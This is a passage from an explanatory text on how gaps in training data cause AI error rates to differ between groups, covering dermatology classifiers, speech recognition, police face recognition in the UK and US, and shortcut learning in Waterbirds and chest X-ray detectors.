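Error gaps between groups can appear even when the cases are otherwise identical. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 286 published cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. Ten comparisons showed significant differences in accuracy with a basic prompt, and none did with a prompt to reason step by step. Only the stated race and sex changed, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the ten differences. The authors stress that Black patients accounted for four of them,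 but an even spread over four racial groups would give two or three.

### Skin disease on dark skin

Dermatology has few images of dark skin to train on, and those images are harder to read. Redness, a sign of many skin diseases, is difficult to capture in a photograph of dark skin, and a camera's colour balance can make this worse.

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) reported the test that most later work refers to. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. A laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, so the correct diagnoses did not depend on anyone's reading of the photographs. They matched 207 images of dark skin (types V and VI on the Fitzpatrick scale) with 208 of light skin (types I and II) as closely as possible by diagnosis, age, sex and date.

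They then ran three existing programs that separate cancers from harmless lesions. The programs had earlier achieved AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their own test data.

| Program | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | Few | Few |

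DeepDerm ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance. ModelDerm detected about 6 of 48 cancers on dark skin, compared with 20 of 49 on light skin. HAM 10000 classified most lesions as harmless on every skin tone because the threshold that suited its original data was wrong for these images.

These images differed from the training data in disease as well as skin tone, because the programs had been trained mostly on common cancers. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's overall AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and its gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but the other two programs still had a gap. ModelDerm had been trained on images of white and Asian patients, and the other two on images of mostly white patients. The wider range of skin tones may have helped, but three programs are too few to be sure.

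Dermatologists who saw only the photographs also did worse on dark skin. They identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin, and for common diseases the figures were 93% and 62%. This suggests the photographs of dark skin were harder to judge. It also means training labels based on photographs will miss more cancers on dark skin.

Harder images cannot be the whole explanation, however. After further training on some of the Stanford images, DeepDerm and HAM 10000 did about equally well on light and dark skin. The photographs must have contained enough information to do this, but the programs had not learned to use it before the further training.

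### Newer skin models and the data behind them

Public data still has too few images of dark skin. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) describes an audit of more than 1.1 million public images of skin conditions. The darkest skin types, V and VI, made up 5.8% of the images, and children made up 3.0%. The collections keep growing, but new data sets add less and less information because many of them show similar cases, according to *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026), a Gesund.at news report on the same project at University Hospital Basel.

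The total number of images for a skin tone overstates how well the data covers it, because a model needs examples of each disease on each skin tone. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) used images of seven diseases from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection. Only 96 of those images showed type VI skin, and one disease had only seven. Duplicates can also inflate the total. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) reports that a widely used set of 33,126 training images shrank to 3,078 after researchers removed duplicates, including repeats from the same patient.

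Tests of newer models still tend to show a gap, though less consistently. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a pooled analysis of 18 studies, found an overall AUC of about 0.88, and accuracy tended to be higher on skin types I to III than on types IV to VI. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested four phone apps, including ChatGPT with the now dated GPT-4o, on 102 of the Stanford images. The apps named the right disease in 25.0% of attempts on light skin and 18.4% on dark skin. The difference, nine correct answers out of 136, could easily be chance, and the apps detected the largest share of cancers on medium skin. They performed poorly on all skin tones, which is a bigger concern than the gap.

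*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their score on the skin type each handles worst. On a selection from Fitzpatrick 17k, the medical model MedGemma 1.5 did worst on type VI, with 28.1%, and SkinGPT-R1, the paper's own model, did worst on type I, with 41.4%. On the Stanford images, SkinGPT-R1's worst score was 7.1%, against 1.4% for LLaVA-Med, an older model. The paper presents this as a fivefold improvement, but SkinGPT-R1 was still wrong about 13 times in 14 on that skin type, too often to be of use to a patient.

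General-purpose models have become much better at diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheaper models on 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, matched the top diagnosis of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, and a third dermatologist did so 28.6% of the time. These figures are averages over all skin types. Only about 18 of the patients reported type V or VI skin, so even a gap of 20 percentage points between them and the other patients could go undetected.

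When a group is rare in the data, it is hard to tell whether a system is ready to use on that group. One example is DERM, a program used in England to sort suspicious skin lesions. NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, concluded in a draft of *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) that DERM was probably accurate on black or brown skin, but that only about 3% of the data came from people with such skin. About 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. If that rate held for everyone, 10,000 referrals would include 300 people with black or brown skin, 18 of them with cancer. The program would find 94% of those cancers if it missed one and 83% if it missed three, so a difference of two patients could decide whether it looks safe.

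NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM while it gathers more evidence. Patients with black or brown skin get an additional review by a healthcare professional (NICE, *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*). This seems a sensible compromise, since it protects those patients and produces the missing data. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

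### Dialects and languages with little data

Speech recognition has similar gaps. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came mainly from how the systems handled pronunciation rather than from differences in grammar or vocabulary.

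For whole languages, the amount of training data predicts much of how well a system performs. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers compared the hours of speech in each language used to train the speech recogniser Whisper with its error rate in that language. The error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in data. At that rate, a language with 1/256 as much speech as another would have about four times its error rate. Languages with their own script and few close relatives in the data, such as Hebrew and Telugu, had higher error rates than their hours predicted, presumably because less of what Whisper learned from other languages applied to them.

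Text models have shown the same pattern. In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam that had been machine-translated from English into many languages. It scored 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 62.0% in Telugu. Swahili and Telugu have similarly tiny shares of the web collection that Wang and colleagues counted, so share alone is unlikely to explain the difference between their scores. Swahili's use of the Latin alphabet may have helped, and poorer translation may have lowered the Telugu score. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and Whisper were, so these figures show how error varied with data at the time, not how large the gaps are today.

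## Face recognition, from training data to police searches

Face recognition has some of the best-measured error gaps between groups, because government laboratories test it on large collections of photographs. Unlike the classifiers described so far, a face recognition system has no fixed list of labels. Almost nobody the police search for was in its training set, so it has to tell apart people it was not trained on.

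### How a face becomes a match

A neural network turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Its training set contains several photographs each of many thousands of people. Training adjusts the weights so that photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two lists a and b, many systems use the cosine similarity:

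$$s(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose each list has only two numbers. Two photographs of one woman give (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of another woman gives (0, 1). The bottom of the fraction is 1 for every pair, so the first two photographs score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The first and third score 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the system reports a match for the first pair but not for the second.

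The police usually compare one photograph, the probe, with a whole database. The system returns the photographs that score above the threshold, highest score first. If the person in the probe is not in the database, anyone it returns is a false positive. If the threshold is too high, the system misses people who are in the database.

If the training set contains many white people and few Black people, the Black faces contribute little to the average loss, as with any rare group. The network can also separate them from most of the other training faces by shared features, such as skin colour, without learning what distinguishes one Black person from another. The lists of numbers it produces for Black faces then end up close together, so two Black strangers tend to get a higher similarity score than two white strangers.

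A small amount of crowding can greatly increase false matches. Suppose scores average 0.2 between white strangers and 0.3 between Black strangers, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 is four standard deviations above the first average and three above the second. About 3 in 100,000 pairs of white strangers would score above it, compared with 135 in 100,000 pairs of Black strangers, or about 43 times as many.

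A search repeats the comparison for every photograph in the database. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

as long as the comparisons are independent. In a database of 1,000 strangers from the same group as the person in the probe, that comes to 3% for a white person and 74% for a Black person.

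The ratio between groups also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, about 2.3% of white pairs and 16% of Black pairs would match. Both groups would have far more errors, but the ratio would be only 7. A claim that a system makes 50 or 100 times as many errors on one group is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the error rates.

### From Gender Shades to NIST's tables

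Much of the public argument about bias in face recognition goes back to *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested how accurately programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ identified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

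These programs classified each face as a man's or a woman's and did not identify anyone. A system can get a woman's gender wrong and still match two photographs of her correctly, so *Gender Shades* is weak evidence about police searches, though people often cite it for that purpose.

In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a study of 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government databases. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, they often produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives. Not every algorithm showed this difference, and those with the most equal error rates across groups were also among the most accurate.

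Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show such a large difference between Asian and white faces. Patrick Grother, the study's main author, called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help. But NIST did not investigate the causes, and a developer's country is only a rough guide to its training data.

NIST still publishes results for new algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. Its tables divide people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall give a false match. It then measures the false match rate in each group by comparing good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region. The test is demanding because such people tend to look more alike than two people chosen at random.

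Even the best algorithms still show large gaps between demographic groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the best system at that time made false matches 358 times as often among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure apparently comes from these tables. It compares two extremes out of 50 groups, so the difference between typical groups is smaller.

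### The test of the UK police software

British police can search the Police National Database's roughly 19 million custody photographs, which were taken when people were detained. They run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's software, which runs these searches.

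The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. It added some of these to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers with a photograph in the database and 3,914 for volunteers without one.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But such a search always returns somebody, even if the person in the probe is not in the database. The laboratory therefore also measured both kinds of error at five thresholds. The table shows correct matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database and false positives per 1,000 searches for people not in it.

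| Threshold | Correct matches | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

At 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men, so race alone does not describe the gap. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

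The ratios are much less certain than the existence of the gap. The test included 60 Black women, and the margin of error on their 9.9% rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of about 0.04%, as expected if every false positive among white people came from a single volunteer. The Black rate is about 140 times the white rate at this threshold, and one more such volunteer would have halved that ratio. At a threshold of 0.7 the ratio is only about 4, although the system would wrongly match far more people in both groups.

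Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive, but the software then missed 81 in 1,000 people who were in the database, up from 10. These errors were also uneven, affecting 17% of Black men, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise on these photographs, since it removes more than nine-tenths of the false positives and loses only 16 more correct matches per 1,000 than 0.8 does.

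The software's errors seem to differ between Asian people and Black women. Asian volunteers had the most correct matches at 0.9 but far more false positives than white volunteers at 0.8, so the software seems to give them higher scores whether or not a match is correct. A threshold of 0.85 for Asian people would produce about the same results as 0.8 does for white people. For Black women, the software is worse at separating true matches from false ones. They would need a threshold close to 0.9 to have as few false positives as white women at 0.8, and the software would then find only about 90% of them, compared with 98.6% of the white women.

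The Home Office has not published the threshold the police use, but according to its summary, the software found the true match in over 99% of test searches at that setting. The laboratory's figures reach 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, so the police threshold was probably in the range where at least a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

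### Who bears a false match

A false match harms someone in the database, whom the police may then treat as a suspect. The person in the probe photograph loses nothing and may even benefit. The two usually belong to the same group, so which groups are harmed depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software.

The laboratory estimated this by weighting its searches to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrested but 9% of the top candidates in false matches at a threshold of 0.7. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of those candidates, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of those candidates.

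False match rates in the real database could differ from those in the test, which used about 30,000 photographs of each group. If the 19 million real photographs follow the same mix as arrests, about 13 million show white men, over 400 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 show Black women, six times as many. More photographs mean more chances of a false match, so at any given threshold the real rates are probably higher for everyone, but the gap between white men and Black women may be narrower.

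### The replacement software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the same test on the software the Home Office chose as a replacement. This software uses a different scoring scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors in any group.

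To see whether a gap remained, the laboratory lowered the threshold until errors appeared. When the new software wrongly returned someone in 5% of searches overall, the rates were 6.6% for Black people, 6.3% for Asian people and 3.5% for white people. These differences were not statistically significant, but there were too few volunteers to rule out a real gap. Even so, the gap is clearly much smaller than before. At an overall rate of 2.0%, the new software's rates were 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for white people. At an overall rate of 2.7%, the old software's rates were 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people.

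The perfect score may not hold in police searches. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible in most of the photographs, whereas a still from a security camera may be blurred and taken from above. Blur can lower the scores of true matches, and a database 100 times larger will contain closer lookalikes. Either could make the two ranges of scores overlap. The Home Office planned to test the new software in operation in early 2026.

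### What causes the gap

The UK test measured the gap in the old software but not its cause. The laboratory's report does not describe Cognitec's training set, so nobody can conclude from the report that a shortage of Black or Asian faces caused the gap. The training mix, similarity between faces, photography and the age of the software are all plausible explanations.

Poor exposure explains missed matches better than false ones. According to NIST, under-exposed photographs of dark skin and over-exposed photographs of light skin make software miss true matches. False positives occur even in excellent photographs, mainly because two faces are anatomically similar. Having too few examples of a group in the training set can also shift that group's scores. Most of the gap in the UK test was in false positives on fairly good photographs, so poor lighting is unlikely to be the main cause of the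 gap.

Some of the evidence that the mix of faces in training data affects accuracy comes from comparing algorithms developed in different countries. In 2011 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that, at settings that kept false matches rare, algorithms from Western developers did better on white faces and algorithms from East Asian developers did better on East Asian faces. A year later, Brendan Klare and colleagues found that training a system on faces from a single racial or age group generally improved its results on that group. But simple methods that don't learn from examples also did worse on women, Black people and young adults in their tests, and training data can't explain those methods' results.

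Later researchers tried to close the gap by balancing the data. Mei Wang and Weihong Deng built a training set with 7,000 people from each of four groups: African, Asian, Indian and white. They then tested how well networks could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. An ordinary network trained on this set was wrong on about 4% of white pairs and between 5% and 6% of pairs from the other groups. Networks trained on photographs of mostly white celebrities had made about twice as many errors on African faces as on white ones, so balancing the data probably helped, but error rates still differed between groups.

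Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) tried deliberately unbalanced training sets. Training only on African faces produced a smaller gap between groups than training on a balanced set, and so did training on mixtures with extra African faces. As with the men's brain scans, some groups may need more examples than others, in which case equal numbers are an arbitrary target.

Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks on sets with different proportions of men and women. A set with equal numbers did not give equal accuracy. The gap in accuracy was smallest when the training set contained more images of men than of women, but the networks with the smallest gap were not the most accurate for either sex.

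In another study that year, Albiero and Bowyer looked for causes in the photographs. Women's hairstyles tend to cover more of the face. When the researchers compared images with equal amounts of visible face, women no longer had more missed matches than men. Pictures of two different women were also more alike, on average, than pictures of two different men, which might explain the extra false matches.

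Similarity between faces is therefore a cause, but it does not make a large gap unavoidable. Cognitec's and Idemia's software received the same photographs of the same people, and only Cognitec's had a large ethnic gap in false positives. Idemia's newer software must have extracted more useful differences from those faces. It is impossible to tell whether this was due to broader training data, more training data or a better network, because the two products may differ in all three.

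Overall, the evidence suggests that the mix of faces in the training data affects how well a network tells members of a group apart, and that leaving a group out is likely to make the network worse at recognizing people in that group. But training on equal numbers of faces from each group does not guarantee equal error rates, and a gap in error rates does not reliably show what was in the training set.

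### The dispute over the police threshold

British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe the events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

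The forces had good reason to worry about missed matches, which can leave violent crimes unsolved. But the number of possible matches is a poor measure of that loss because it includes false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true in real searches, most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. However, real probe photographs are often worse, so the higher threshold may also have removed many true matches. The police could have settled this by checking how many of the lost leads were correct.

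The reliability of a match also depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose the police search for 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and 100 of them are in the database. On the laboratory's figures, about 99 of those 100 searches would find the right woman, and 89 of the other 900 would return only strangers, so nearly half of the searches with a result would contain no correct match. With 1,000 white people, the software would also find about 99 of the 100 in the database, but fewer than one of the other 900 searches would return a stranger. An officer who sees only the list of candidates cannot tell that the results are less reliable for Black women.

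In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data-protection regulator, said it was disappointed that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### From a possible match to an arrest

The Home Office responds that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator must compare the faces, an investigating officer must review the match, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. If police always followed these steps, a false match would usually take up some of their time without harming the wrongly matched person.

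In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match is only a lead and not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article on the inspection, reports that some acted without enough further enquiries, and that this led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Officers had also uploaded blurred search images and pictures with several faces.

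The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so the people in them can still come up as false matches. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned a possible match. Even a low rate of careless checking could affect many people at that volume.

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is weak evidence that there were none, because it relies on forces to notice and report their own mistakes. The New Statesman (2026) describes the arrest of a man, Choudhury, after a system wrongly matched him to another man of South Asian heritage in security footage. He said he had never visited the city. Thames Valley Police had about 40 officers who were exceptionally good at recognising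 faces, but their trainer says nobody consulted them before the arrest.

The United States has more documented cases. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. A detective showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included this one. She had seen the video but not the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

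The line-up depended on the face search, although it looked like separate evidence. A face search picks out the people in a large database who most resemble the person in the video. A witness who then compares the video with one of these lookalikes and five other people will tend to choose the lookalike, even if the match is wrong.

Detroit police also wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023. The victim had picked her old police photograph from a line-up that followed a face search. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. Police in Georgia held Randal Quran Reid for six days in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Police could have discovered the mistake in both cases by asking a simple question.

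By January 2025 the Washington Post had identified at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a face match. Most of them were Black, which fits the error gaps that NIST measured. But eight cases are too few to separate the effect of the software from the effects of whom police search for, whose photographs they hold and which cases newspapers report.

Better software would make some of these errors rarer, but it cannot replace the checks. Many American systems return a fixed number of candidates, with no minimum similarity score. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, however accurate the software is and whatever group the culprit belongs to.

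Detroit changed its rules in 2024 when it settled a lawsuit from Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must have other evidence linking the person to the crime. In November 2026, the British government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

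## Patterns that hold only in the training data

If nearly every picture of a duck in a training set shows water, a model can learn to recognise ducks by the water. Pictures of ducks on dry land would correct this, but they are rare or absent. The water is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training set but not in general.

### Waterbirds on land

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds to study shortcuts under controlled conditions. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto pictures of forests, lakes and the sea. A model must decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type have a matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on repairing models that rely on shortcuts, lists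 the counts.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly but misclassifies every picture in the two small cells. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the data and tested it on new pictures from each cell. The averages below weight each cell by its share of the training set, as an ordinary test set from the same source would.

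| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| Background only (calculated) | 95.0% | 0% |
| Network after one pass through the training set | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Network after 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |

Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so misclassifying 40% of them adds about half a percentage point to the average error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, so some of the measured errors may be correct answers.

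In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied how often the background matched the bird in versions of the Waterbirds image dataset. They also tested neural networks on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst cell, ordinary pictures | Worse bird type, grey background |
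|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird against a mismatched background could recognise the birds when the background was removed. It had learned about both bird and background, but it gave the background too much weight when the two didn't match. Earlier training on ImageNet probably helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without ImageNet training. *ExMap*, however, reports that an ordinary network was only 44.2% accurate on birds without their backgrounds, so the result may depend on how researchers train the network or remove the background.

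### Why training often settles on the easier feature

A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose one input describes the background and the other describes the bird. The background fills more of the picture, so its signal is 3 for water and −3 for land, while the bird's signal is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The right answer is also 1 or −1, and the model is

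$$y = w_1 \times \text{background} + w_2 \times \text{bird}$$

If the background always matches the bird, any weights with 3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 1 fit every picture perfectly. These include weights that use only the bird (w<sub>1</sub> = 0, w<sub>2</sub> = 1) or only the background (w<sub>1</sub> = 1/3, w<sub>2</sub> = 0). As in the copying network, each change to a weight is proportional to the error times the input, so w<sub>1</sub> changes three times as fast as w<sub>2</sub>. Starting from zero, training ends at w<sub>1</sub> = 0.3 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0.1. For a waterbird on land, the model then outputs −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and classifies it as a landbird.

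Now suppose that 5 in every 100 training pictures have the wrong background. Only the bird-only rule fits all the pictures, and training moves the model toward it, but more than 50 times as slowly as the model first learned to use the background. Sagawa and colleagues got similar results. After one pass through the training data, their network did little better on the worst cell than the background-only rule, and it improved a great deal over the next 299 passes. By the end it also classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Unlike a model with two weights, a large network can memorise such exceptions, and this one had probably memorised many of them.

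A feature can also be easier to learn because it is simpler. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the right answer. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network got 0% of the mismatched test pictures right. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, the network learned to tell the vehicles apart well. Even a few exceptions in the training data can therefore make a large difference to what a network learns.

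### Equal test scores, different rules

The model with two weights can also learn the right rule by luck. If its weights start at −0.3 and 0.9 instead of zero, the same training on matching pictures ends at 0 and 1, so the model relies on the bird alone. This model and the one with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the training set equally well. Testing them on more matching pictures cannot reveal the difference, even though they classify every waterbird on land differently.

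D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally well on data from the same source as the training data. They compare such a procedure to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. The models they trained with different random seeds are an example.

Other shortcuts arise because they raise the test score. Doctors often draw ink marks beside skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and they may base that suspicion on things the photograph does not show. A model that uses the ink can then score higher than any model that ignores it, so every well-trained model will tend to have the same fault. Removing the shortcut lowers the score, and a builder who judges by that score will put it back. With underspecification, by contrast, a model that follows the right rule can score just as well as one that uses a shortcut,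 but ordinary testing gives the builder no reason to choose it.

### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

The best-known medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH's hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

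The researchers trained networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each network's AUC for pneumonia.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 when Zech and colleagues tested it on a pooled set from the same two hospitals, much higher than at either hospital alone. A network can score well on the pooled set by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. If every Mount Sinai patient is ranked above every NIH patient, then in pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia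 comes first about 73% of the time and ties another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for this ranking.

A network could easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The clues included metal markers that show the patient's left or right side.

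To check whether networks use such differences, the researchers drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how many had pneumonia. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and from Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on new patients from those two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers had kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same.

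Pooling the data may still have helped. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, although only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide. The clearest problem was that the test greatly overstated how well the network performed.

### COVID-19 detectors with two empty cells

Early in the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from two collections of images, one of patients with the disease and one of patients without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical data set with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH of people without the disease. Because all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from the second, any consistent difference between the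 collections, even in the lettering on the images, predicts the disease perfectly in this data set.

The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia in Spain. Training on Spanish images instead did not solve the problem. Although these images all came from one region, the COVID-19 images were still in a separate collection from the others, and the networks again did badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler networks had the same weakness.

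DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual X-rays to see what the networks relied on. They swapped the left and right markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) rose about a million-fold for the patient without COVID-19 and fell nearly 300-fold for the patient with it. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects.

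Testing at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If COVID-19 patients differ from other patients in these ways in both, a network can use those differences and still perform well on the test. Some of the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

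A model can also learn to recognise a disease by signs of its treatment. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, point out that some X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat it. A model that relies on the drain will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and may miss those who still need a diagnosis. The paper also cites a review of 62 studies of machine learning for COVID-19, which found none with potential for clinical use.

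Collecting data more carefully can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tools that look for differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19 images and other images. The tools detected such differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

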